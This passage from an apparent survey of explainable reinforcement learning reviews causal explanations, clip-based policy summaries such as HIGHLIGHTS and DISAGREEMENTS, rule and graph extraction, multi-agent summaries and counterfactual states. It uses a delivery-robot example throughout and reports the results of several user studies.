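- For "Why not build barracks?", it follows the arrows from that action too and calculates the values under which barracks would have been the right choice. It then reports only the variables that differ.

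In the example, the agent has one supply depot, and the calculation shows that it would build barracks if it had three. The other variables are the same, so the user is told that the agent prefers to build a depot because it needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings. This answer omits the number three, which would help the user predict when the agent will switch to barracks.

The graph and its equations describe the game rather than the agent's own calculations. Madumal and colleagues tested their fidelity to the agent by using them to predict its next action. The best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II, but only between 57% and 74% in four of the other five environments, where explanations based on the graph would often have given reasons for an action the agent did not take.

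They then tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, split into four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent, and three of the groups could ask why it did or did not take an action. One group received the causal answers, another received more detailed causal answers, and a third learned only which variable an action was likely to increase. The fourth group received no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

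| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that learned only the relevant variable (p = 0.034). The group given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the participants without explanations had learned very little from the clips. When "I don't know" earned no points, participants averaged the equivalent of about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 without.

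This is better evidence than a preference survey, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips. They did slightly worse on the half of these clips that showed behaviour they could predict only by combining several explanations. Much of the benefit did not show in participants' own ratings, since the causal group did not rate its understanding or its trust in the agent significantly higher than the other groups did. However, the study used the environment in which the graph predicted the agent best, so the explanations might help less elsewhere.

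A hand-made graph can also be wrong, for instance if its designer mistakes noise for the cause of collisions. Madumal and colleagues argue that designers can fairly easily specify the direction of cause and effect by hand and can test their assumptions against the data. But the data cannot separate noise from crowding if the two always occur together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) replaces the hand-made graph with one learned from data. Someone still has to supply the variables, so the method could not use the delivery robot's camera images directly unless another program first identified the crowd.

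## Summarising a policy by showing selected moments of behaviour

Reward bars and causal answers explain one decision at a time. Someone who has to choose between two delivery robots, or decide when a robot can drive unsupervised, needs to know how the robots behave in many situations. They could watch the robots work, but most of the driving would be uneventful, and they might give up before anything important happened.

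One way to summarise a policy is to show a few short clips of the agent's behaviour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines the problem as choosing k clips from recordings of an agent to give people a sense of what it can and cannot do. Each clip is a run of l consecutive states with the actions the agent took.

### Moments when a mistake would be costly

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm looks for states in which the choice of action makes a large difference. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the Q-values of the best and the worst action:

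I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

For the delivery agent, importance at the depot is 14 − 13 = 1. Suppose the robot is halfway along the ring road, 3 minutes from the clinic, with a pedestrian ahead. Pedestrians are so rare on this road that they do not affect the values at the depot. Stopping for a minute is worth 20 − 3 − 1 = 16, and driving on is worth 20 − 3 − 30 = −13. Importance here is 16 − (−13) = 29, so the summary will include this moment before it includes the depot.

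The algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs in a simulator.

1. The program keeps the most recent l states and actions in memory.
2. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
3. It adds the state to a list if the list has fewer than k entries. If the list is full, the state replaces the least important entry, provided that it is more important.
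4. The simulation continues for a few more steps before the program saves the clip, so that viewers see what happened before and after the important state.
5. The program adds nothing else until a set number of states have passed, which prevents clips from overlapping.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each. Within a clip, ten states came after the important one.

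The five most important moments may all be alike, for example five stops for pedestrians. To avoid this repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state on the list, rather than with the least important. The delivery robot starts every trip at the depot, so a depot clip joins the list early. The basic algorithm drops this clip once there are enough pedestrian clips, but the variant compares each new pedestrian clip with an earlier one and keeps the depot. The result depends on the order of events. If pedestrian clips already fill the list when the robot first crosses a narrow bridge, the bridge clip is added only if it is more important than the pedestrian clip it most resembles.

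### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people each saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. At that second ratio, someone who was right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The reported p-value for the comparison with random clips is 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to about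 0.008, which is still significant. Most of the advantage over random clips came from one pair, the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The opening clips were misleading about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took early turns that looked risky.

The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When participants compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with the basic algorithm. The two algorithms did not differ significantly for the other pairs. Participants often mentioned that the more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary showed the weakest agent being eaten by a ghost, so the benefit may have depended largely on that one clip.

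Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped them most with the middle pair, but they were no more confident about that pair than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that people do not realise how much a short summary leaves out. Picking the better agent is an objective measure, but it does not test whether participants can predict what either agent will do. Amir and Amir suggest testing this in future.

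### Other ways to measure importance

The gap between the best and worst actions depends heavily on the worst one, even if no trained agent would take it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, found that this measure worked badly in an Atari version of Pac-Man with nine actions, some of which overlap, such as "left" and "up-left". They used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a third measure, the gap between the best action and the average, to find what they call critical states.

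The delivery robot example shows how much the choice matters. In the table below, the second column adds the option of driving into a wall, worth −86. The last column adds the option of swerving around the pedestrian, worth 16, the same as stopping.

| Measure | Depot | Depot with a wall | Pedestrian | Pedestrian with room to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 100 | 29 | 29 |
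| Best minus average | 0.5 | 33.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 |

With the first two measures, a wall that the robot would never hit makes the depot look more important than the pedestrian. The third measure avoids this, but it gives the pedestrian no importance if there are two equally good ways to avoid an accident.

Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values, by how concentrated the policy is. They use entropy, which is low when the agent nearly always takes the same action:

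H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

An agent that takes the ring road on 70% of trips has an entropy of 0.88 bits at the depot, while one that stops for pedestrians 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits when it meets one. The measure works only if the agent varies its actions when the choice matters little. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, and every state would then count as critical, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that also rewards randomness. They still found Q-values more reliable, because an agent can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

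*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* notes that low-entropy states, in which the agent is confident, can reveal its capabilities, while states in which it is indecisive can reveal its limitations. Other criteria it lists for selecting states are how often the agent visits a state and whether the state is better or worse than those around it.

### Deciding when to take control

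Huang and colleagues want users to compare the agent's critical states with the states they would consider critical themselves. A passenger who sees that a self-driving car's critical states include stopping at an empty crossing may decide not to ride in it. If none of the car's critical states involves a pedestrian outside a crossing, the passenger should be ready to take over when such a pedestrian appears.

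They first tested how people respond to errors in a set of critical states. In the study, 72 participants judged an agent that played the video game Pong. One group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games, and five groups saw hand-picked critical states with at most one error. Participants who saw the agent take a wrong action trusted it significantly less than those who saw no errors. A missing or unnecessary critical state had no significant effect on ratings, though there was weak evidence that participants shown these errors took control more often. This is a problem for the method because a missing state is one where the user most needs to step in, so people have to notice its absence.

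In the main study, 60 participants judged two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second about once every 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a one-minute recording. To avoid repetition, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

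Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated their trust in the better policy higher, but this difference was not significant. The summaries therefore helped them tell the policies apart, but also made them less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

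### Examples from which a viewer could work out the rest

Other methods begin with an assumption about how viewers generalise from examples. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the set of k examples T that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where M is a model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy that this viewer would infer from the examples, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. They compare two models of the viewer.

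- An imitating viewer expects the agent to act as it did in similar situations. For this viewer, the program repeatedly adds the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.
- A reward-inferring viewer works out what the agent values and then what it would do to get it. Each example rules out some possible rewards, and the program looks for a small set of examples that together rule out as many as the whole policy would.

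Suppose a viewer knows the travel times and collision risks of both roads but not how the delivery robot weighs them. Let the robot lose m points per minute and c points per collision. When it takes the ring road, the viewer can infer that 6m ≤ 4m + 0.1c, so a collision must count at least as much as 20 minutes. When it stops for the pedestrian, the viewer learns only that a collision counts at least as much as one minute, which already follows from the depot clip. The depot clip is therefore more useful to this viewer, even though its importance is 1 and the pedestrian clip's is 29. An imitating viewer would need both clips, because the depot looks nothing like a road with a pedestrian on it.

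Lage and colleagues simulated both kinds of viewer in three tasks: moving around a coloured grid, playing Pac-Man and choosing drugs for HIV patients. The simulated viewers usually predicted best from summaries made for their own way of reasoning. For the study with people, the researchers chose summaries and test questions for which this pattern held. On these questions, simulated viewers were right 67% to 100% of the time with a matching summary and 11% to 33% with the other one.

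Each of 147 people then received one summary and had to predict nine of the agent's actions and explain how they made their predictions.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring rewards | One participant | 27% |
| Accuracy with the summary for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with the summary for reward-inferrers | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25% | 20% |

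The HIV results support the idea that a summary should match how people reason. Almost all participants whose method was clear had reasoned by imitation, and participants predicted significantly better with the summary designed for imitation (p < 0.001). In the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference, even among participants who inferred rewards. Those who inferred rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated, so how participants reasoned seems to have mattered more in this task than which examples they saw.

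The real viewers also paid attention to different things from the simulated ones. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the grid, although they had been told that only the colours mattered. Others compared the shapes of the bar charts that represented HIV patients. A program that models its viewers therefore has to predict both what they will notice and how they will reason. Lage and colleagues suggest involving users in the selection, because people may reason differently even about the same task.

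*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that uses a model of its observer to choose which parts of an image to highlight, based on what the observer would infer from them. In a simulation with coloured tunnels, the agent mostly highlighted obstacles and the areas that gave it a reward. It left out other colours because highlighting them would have suggested to the modelled observer that it was following a different policy. These preliminary results come from a few examples and do not show whether real observers would draw the inferences that the model predicts. They concern highlighted areas rather than clips, but a program could choose clips on the same principle.

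### Where two agents disagree

Summaries made separately for two agents can be hard to compare. Suppose a second delivery agent loses only 15 points for a collision. It values the market at 20 − 4 − 1.5 = 14.5 and the ring road at 14, so it takes the market, but it still stops for pedestrians. The first agent's summary might show it stopping on the ring road, and the second's might show it stopping in the market. The viewer could not tell whether the agents would choose different routes for the same delivery or were making different deliveries.

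Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, present an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that places both agents in the same situation.

1. One agent, the leader, acts in the simulator. In each state, the program checks what the other agent would do.
2. If the two actions differ, the other agent takes over for a fixed number of steps while the program records where it goes.
3. The program returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues.
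4. After several simulations, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations arise.
5. The program ranks the disagreements by importance and shows the top few, with both agents on the screen at once.

For the ranking, the program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The value V(s) of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. If the agents have reached states s₁ and s₂ when the recording stops, the importance of the disagreement is

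|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|.

A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right scores close to zero if both cars end up in the same place. But this measure ignores what happens on the way. If the recording continues until both robots reach the clinic, their disagreement about which road to take will score zero, even though one risked a collision.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average and the others 55,000 and 50,000. Participants who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs of agents than those who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group seem to have misjudged the best agent because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs, which they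 took for indecision.

In a second study, 45 people saw both kinds of summary for cars on a motorway and judged which of two cars gave more priority to, for example, speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries led to significantly better answers for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. There was no significant advantage for the other pair. Participants had no clear preference between the methods, and the type of summary did not significantly affect participants' confidence or satisfaction in either study.

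Amitai and Amir showed participants both agents together. In the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, participants had to remember the other policy, which may be why contrast helped them less.

### Adding reasons to the moments

Clips show what an agent does but not why. Septon, Huber and colleagues (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022) therefore added bar charts that split the Q-value by kind of reward. They tested four kinds of summary, which showed either HIGHLIGHTS moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without the bars. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Participants had to work out which reward most influenced each agent's choices, for example the one for driving fast or the one for changing lanes.

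The bars improved accuracy in both settings, whichever moments they accompanied. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS moments were better than random ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. With bars, the choice of moments made no significant overall difference. Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments may still help when the rewards for two actions are close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants identified this preference as follows.

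| Moments | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for the last two figures, 44% and 55%, overlap considerably, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain.

The study probably favoured the bars, since they displayed almost exactly what participants had to work out. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Summaries with bars also used still images, while the others used video. The agents were trained with HRA, which Juozapaitis and colleagues found can produce inaccurate values for the separate rewards.

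Huber and colleagues had earlier combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps of the game screen. They compared important moments with likely ones, showing each kind with and without the maps. Participants picked the better of two Pac-Man agents and described the agents' strategies. Those who saw important moments did significantly better and were more satisfied. The maps helped people recognise some of the information an agent relied on, but in most cases did not significantly improve performance.

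The maps themselves may be one reason. Huber and colleagues checked whether the maps changed when they replaced parts of the agent's network with random values. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but they were not sensitive enough to its final layers, which calculate the Q-value of each action, so they do not clearly distinguish one action from another. For example, a map might show that Pac-Man was reacting to a ghost without showing why it went left rather than right.

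### What the clips can hide

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss the mistakes that users most need to see. If the delivery agent never encountered a pedestrian in training, it might value stopping at 16 and driving on at 17. It would then hit the pedestrian, but HIGHLIGHTS would score the moment's importance as 1 instead of 29 and might leave it out of the summary. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may fail to identify important states, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents, which would help here only if at least one of the others had learned about pedestrians.

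The agent's own behaviour also limits what the summary can include. The delivery agent always takes the ring road, so its simulations contain no clips of the market. A user who wants to know what the agent would do if roadworks closed the ring road has to start a simulation in the market.

The sample is also biased towards dramatic moments. Even if a pedestrian appears on only one trip in a thousand, all five clips may show the robot braking for a pedestrian. Viewers could conclude that the robot is often close to an accident, or that it is good at handling danger, when it spends nearly all its time on an empty road. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Random clips show ordinary behaviour better but are likely to miss rare dangers.

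Finally, viewers have to interpret the clips themselves and can misread them, like the participants who mistook the best Frogger player for an indecisive one. Interpretation is harder when the agent does not act in a visible world. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes summaries as unsuitable for tasks without visual input, such as those of a personal assistant. Lage and colleagues did present HIV treatment as bar charts, but participants predicted fewer than half of the agent's choices correctly even with the better summary.

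## Summarising a policy as rules, graphs and sentences

People who watch video clips of an agent have to work out what it is responding to. A written summary can describe the pattern directly, for example "The robot takes the ring road when the market is crowded." A program can produce such sentences from recorded behaviour using only logic and a fixed template. Other programs turn the policy into a decision tree or a graph.

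### From recorded behaviour to a sentence

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers questions about how a robot behaves. It works for both hand-written control code and trained agents. For the delivery robot, the method has six steps.

1. A person names conditions in words, such as "the market is crowded", and supplies a test for each one that a program can run on any state.
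2. The program records the robot's behaviour.
3. A user asks, "When do you take the ring road?" The program separates the recorded states in which the robot takes it from those in which it doesn't.
4. It turns each state into a row of true and false conditions.
5. It looks for the shortest logical description that covers every row in the first group and none in the second.
6. It inserts the description into a template: "I take the ring road when ..."

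Suppose the robot avoids the market when it is crowded, and also on wet, dark evenings when puddles are hard to see.

| Crowded | Raining | Dark | Takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Describing the five "yes" rows separately would take fifteen conditions, so the program merges rows that differ in only one condition. The last four rows merge into "crowded", because the robot takes the ring road whatever the weather and light. The fourth and eighth rows merge into "raining and dark". The answer is "I take the ring road when the market is crowded, or when it is raining and dark."

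The answer depends on what the recording contains and which conditions are listed. If the recording has no quiet market on a wet, dark evening, the program can count the fourth row either way, and the shortest description is "when the market is crowded". A user would then wrongly expect the robot to drive through the market on such an evening. If the list of conditions left out darkness, the robot would seem to choose differently in identical situations, and no description would fit.

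### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state to choose an action. The obvious way to extract one from a neural network is to record what the agent does and train a tree to imitate it. Trees made this way often perform poorly when they control the robot themselves. If the tree mistakenly steers the robot into a crowded market, which the agent always avoids, it is likely to make further mistakes because the recording has no examples of what to do there.

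*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER. VIPER runs the tree, records the action the original agent would have taken in each state the tree reached, and adds these examples to the training data. It then trains a new tree and repeats the process. It also gives more weight to states where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected reward, using the same measure of importance as HIGHLIGHTS.

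The weighting matters because a rule can have high average fidelity and still make serious errors. Suppose the delivery robot meets a pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 recorded states, and it stops in those and drives on in the rest. The rule "always drive on" has a fidelity of 99%, but a robot following it would hit every pedestrian. Stopping on an empty road loses 1 point and failing to stop for a pedestrian loses 29, so the 10 pedestrian states have 290 of the total weight of 1,280. Weighted by importance, the rule's fidelity is 77%.

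The problem gets worse when a summary has to be short. Suppose the robot also pauses for no good reason in 20 of the 1,000 states, and the summary has room for only one exception to "always drive on". Including the pauses would raise average fidelity by 2 percentage points, compared with 1 for the pedestrians, so a program that maximises average fidelity would include the harmless pauses and leave out the pedestrians.

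### Graphs of what the agent does next

A rule gives the agent's action but not what happens afterwards. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent's action leads from one group to another.

Their program starts with recorded steps and discards those in which the current policy would act differently. It puts states with the same action in one group, then splits the groups by features that are either present or absent. The importance of feature f in group c is

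I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁)√(p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from it. If 20% of the states in a group have snow, and their average value is 10 rather than 15, the importance of snow is 5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 2. The program keeps splitting on the feature whose importance is largest in size, and stops when none exceeds a chosen threshold. To find the arrows, it counts how many recorded steps from each group lead to each of the others.

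The method assumes that states with the same action and similar values have similar futures. This assumption can fail, because a long, safe road and a short, risky one may have the same value.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on simulated manufacturing tasks in which making one item requires others. In one graph, the agent made the final item whenever it had items 2 and 3, the exact parts required, so an operator could check the policy against the rules of the task. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. When given one action for each state in a 10% sample of the non-terminal states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. With 80% of those states, it was right 98.7% of the time. Each extra item doubled the number of states, but the number of groups in the graph grew less than proportionally to the number of items.

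Predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when each action had only one possible result. When results depended on chance, predictions further ahead were less accurate, because the graph averages the different probabilities within a group. These tests used policies and values computed by an exact method rather than learned by a neural network, and did not involve users.

### Choosing the size of a graph and labelling it

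McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, add labels in words and let users choose how detailed the graph should be. Their program records fewer than 500 steps and arranges them in a tree of groups. Cutting the tree near the top gives a few large groups, and cutting it lower down gives many small ones. To recommend a height, the program minimises

value error + average entropy + α × number of groups.

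The value error measures how well the arrows account for the agent's values. The entropy is low if the agent nearly always takes the same action within a group. The parameter α sets the penalty for size: if α is 0.05, four extra groups are worthwhile only if they reduce the other two terms by more than 0.2 in total. One weakness is that the value error is squared, so multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply this term by 100. The program might then recommend a larger graph even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

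The program labels each group with conditions that the user has written. McCalmon and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's method often produced no label, because a single exception was enough to rule out a condition. CAPS includes a condition if it holds in a large enough share of the group's states. It joins conditions with "and" if they tend to occur together and with "or" otherwise. Another reason to avoid exact minimisation is that the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of conditions (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*).

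The more tolerant labels can be vague. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, the older method produced no label for one group, while the CAPS label included "cart is either moving left or right", which rules out only a stationary cart.

To measure fidelity, McCalmon and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks and averaged the results over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of graph in every task except a simple grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method did better because it could almost memorise the action for each state. A graph with a node for every state could reproduce a fixed policy perfectly, but it would be too large to read. The small recording is also a risk, because 500 steps would probably not include a pedestrian who appears on one trip in a thousand.

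McCalmon and colleagues also recruited 120 people online for a study of Mountain Car, a task in which a car must roll back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Participants saw a picture of the car with either one of three graphs or no graph. They had to predict the next action and, if they had a graph, find the group in it that matched the picture. One of the graphs came from *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016), which illustrates groups with pictures.

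| Graph | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract reports a larger advantage, 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses for each graph. Without a graph, people did far worse than chance, presumably because they expected the car to accelerate towards the goal. CAPS clearly did better than the other two graphs, but much of its advantage probably came from its labels, since the others had no labels in words. Participants also learned the correct group before they predicted the action, so they could read the answer off the arrows. The study therefore shows that labels help people find their place in a graph, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the car's strategy.

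### Teams that share one policy

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a graph of a multi-agent policy soon becomes unreadable. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) gives an example with two ground robots and a drone. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any of them can fight a fire. With only six conditions, the graph has 63 states and 577 transitions.

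Their program reduces the graph to the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. To find this path, it gives each transition of probability p a length of −log p, so that the shortest path has the largest product of probabilities. It then shows only the moments when robots complete a task.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | | Remove obstacle | |
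| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | |
| Drone | Rescue victim | | Fight fire |

The most probable path may still be unlikely. This one has seven transitions. If each had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the exact path only 21% of the time. Many other paths may lead to the same chart, but the chart does not show how many.

The program also answers three types of question: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. A direct extension of Hayes and Shah's method produced the answer that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. This answer omits the second robot needed for the rescue. Boggess and colleagues therefore use knowledge of the task to keep only the relevant agents, conditions and combinations of actions.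 With four robots, the unfiltered method had produced no answer to a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered one took 31 milliseconds. The filtered method needed less than 4 seconds for a warehouse with 19 robots.

The filter can make an answer less faithful. If the team has learned to abandon victims whenever it detects a fire, the answer should tell the user about the fire condition, but the filter removes it because the rules of the task do not connect fires with rescues.

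In a study of 116 people, participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. They answered 5.2 out of 6 correctly with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. The reported tests seem to treat each person's several responses as independent, but the differences are large. Participants rated the filtered answers higher on all seven measures, but rated the charts significantly higher than the animations only for completeness, even though the charts doubled their scores.

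### Teams whose members act independently

Robots with separate policies may see only their own surroundings and have no shared clock, so listing events in a single sequence can suggest an order that none of them observed. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead uses a Hasse diagram, which shows the order of events only where it is known.

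Suppose robot 1 clears snow and then helps to open a gate. Robot 2 collects a parcel, helps with the gate and delivers the parcel. The program creates one node per task, lists the robots involved and draws an arrow from each task to the next task the same robot does. Arrows run from the snow and the parcel to the gate, and from the gate to the delivery. No path connects the snow with the parcel, because neither robot's sequence of tasks shows which came first. If robot 3 helps with the snow and then with the delivery, the program removes the direct arrow between those tasks, because the path through the gate already implies their order.

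An arrow records what happened in one run, so the order it shows may be a habit or an accident, not a requirement. To answer questions, the program compares many runs to separate what must be true from what may be true. For example, it might answer that two robots can finish task C only after task A is done, and that task B "may need to be completed" too.

Boggess and colleagues compared their summaries with a baseline that shows a separate graph for each agent. The table gives the largest setting in each domain.

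| Setting | Nodes in their diagram | Nodes in the baseline | Certain conditions in a "when" answer | Uncertain conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 9 agents | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging, 9 agents | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 |
| Opening doors, 7 agents | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 |

The diagrams are much smaller partly because each covers one run, while the baseline covers 100. In the search-and-rescue setting, the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so none was typical. In the warehouse, an answer with 153 uncertain conditions would be of little use.

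Two small user studies used the baseline for comparison. In the first, 20 participants saw the three most frequent plans as tables of assignments and lists of ordering rules. They answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the baseline, but again rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. In the second, 21 participants predicted what robots would do in a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. They did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question and rated them higher on every measure. The baseline never mentioned uncertain conditions and pooled the explanations for the separate robots, so the study does not isolate the effect of the word "may".

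## Which change in the situation would have changed the decision

A rule such as "I take the ring road when the market is crowded" does not tell the user how much thinner the crowd would have to be for the robot to choose the market. A counterfactual state answers that question for a single decision. It is a state close to the actual one in which the agent would act differently. If the agent takes action a in state s and the user asks about action a′, the program looks for the state s′ that minimises

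d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′,

where d measures how far apart two states are.

Suppose the delivery robot can see how crowded the market is and has learned accurate Q-values for every level of crowding. If the probability of a collision is p, the market is worth 20 − 4 − 30p and the ring road is worth 14. The robot therefore takes the market when

16 − 30p > 14, which means p < 2/30 = 1/15, or about 6.7%.

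The actual probability of a collision in the market is 10%, so the explanation is that the robot would have gone through the market if that probability had been below 6.7%.

Other answers are also correct. The robot would have gone through the market if that drive took less than 3 minutes, or if the ring road took more than 7. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the designer of d weighs a minute against a percentage point of risk. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* lists further criteria for choosing among valid answers, such as changing few features and keeping the new state realistic. It also notes that an agent's decision can depend on its goals and objectives as well as on the current state. The robot would have gone through the market despite today's 10% risk if the penalty for a collision were less than 20 points, but a search that varies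 only the state cannot find this answer.

### Generating images in which the agent acts differently

When an agent plays a video game, the state is an image, and solving an inequality won't find the nearest image that would change the agent's action. Altering the pixels directly works badly because the agent may switch actions in response to changes too small for a person to see, and one existing method for image classifiers filled game screens with snow-like specks.

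Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained additional networks to redraw the screen instead. They left the agent's own network unchanged. It turns the image into 256 numbers, then turns those into a probability for each action.

| Network | Input | Training goal |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Game image | Compress the image into 16 numbers that do not reveal the agent's action |
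| Discriminator | The 16 numbers | Predict the agent's action probabilities anyway |
| Generator | The 16 numbers and the action probabilities | Redraw the original image |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | The agent's 256 numbers | Re-express them as 128 numbers that can change slightly and still describe a plausible state |

The encoder and the discriminator train against each other. If the 16 numbers still revealed the action, the generator could redraw the image without using the action probabilities, and changing those probabilities would then not change the image.

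To show when the agent would move right, the program starts from the 128 numbers for the current screen, z₀, and looks for numbers z that minimise

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z)).

The first term keeps z close to its starting value, and the second falls as "move right" becomes more likely. The program converts z into action probabilities and passes them to the generator along with the original 16 numbers. In one example from the game Space Invaders, the agent would move right instead of moving left and shooting if an enemy disappeared from the screen.

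The generated images looked fairly realistic, with 30 people rating them 4.00 on average on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), compared with 4.97 for real screens. In the main study, 60 people tried to work out which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. In one group of 30, 17 people picked the faulty agent after watching videos. After they had also seen generated images for 20 situations, 27 picked it and 18 identified the fault, which nobody had done from the videos alone. The other group watched the videos and then saw real screens, chosen from 25 million recorded ones as the most similar in which the agent had acted differently. The number who picked the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, because even the most similar screen often looked very different from the original.

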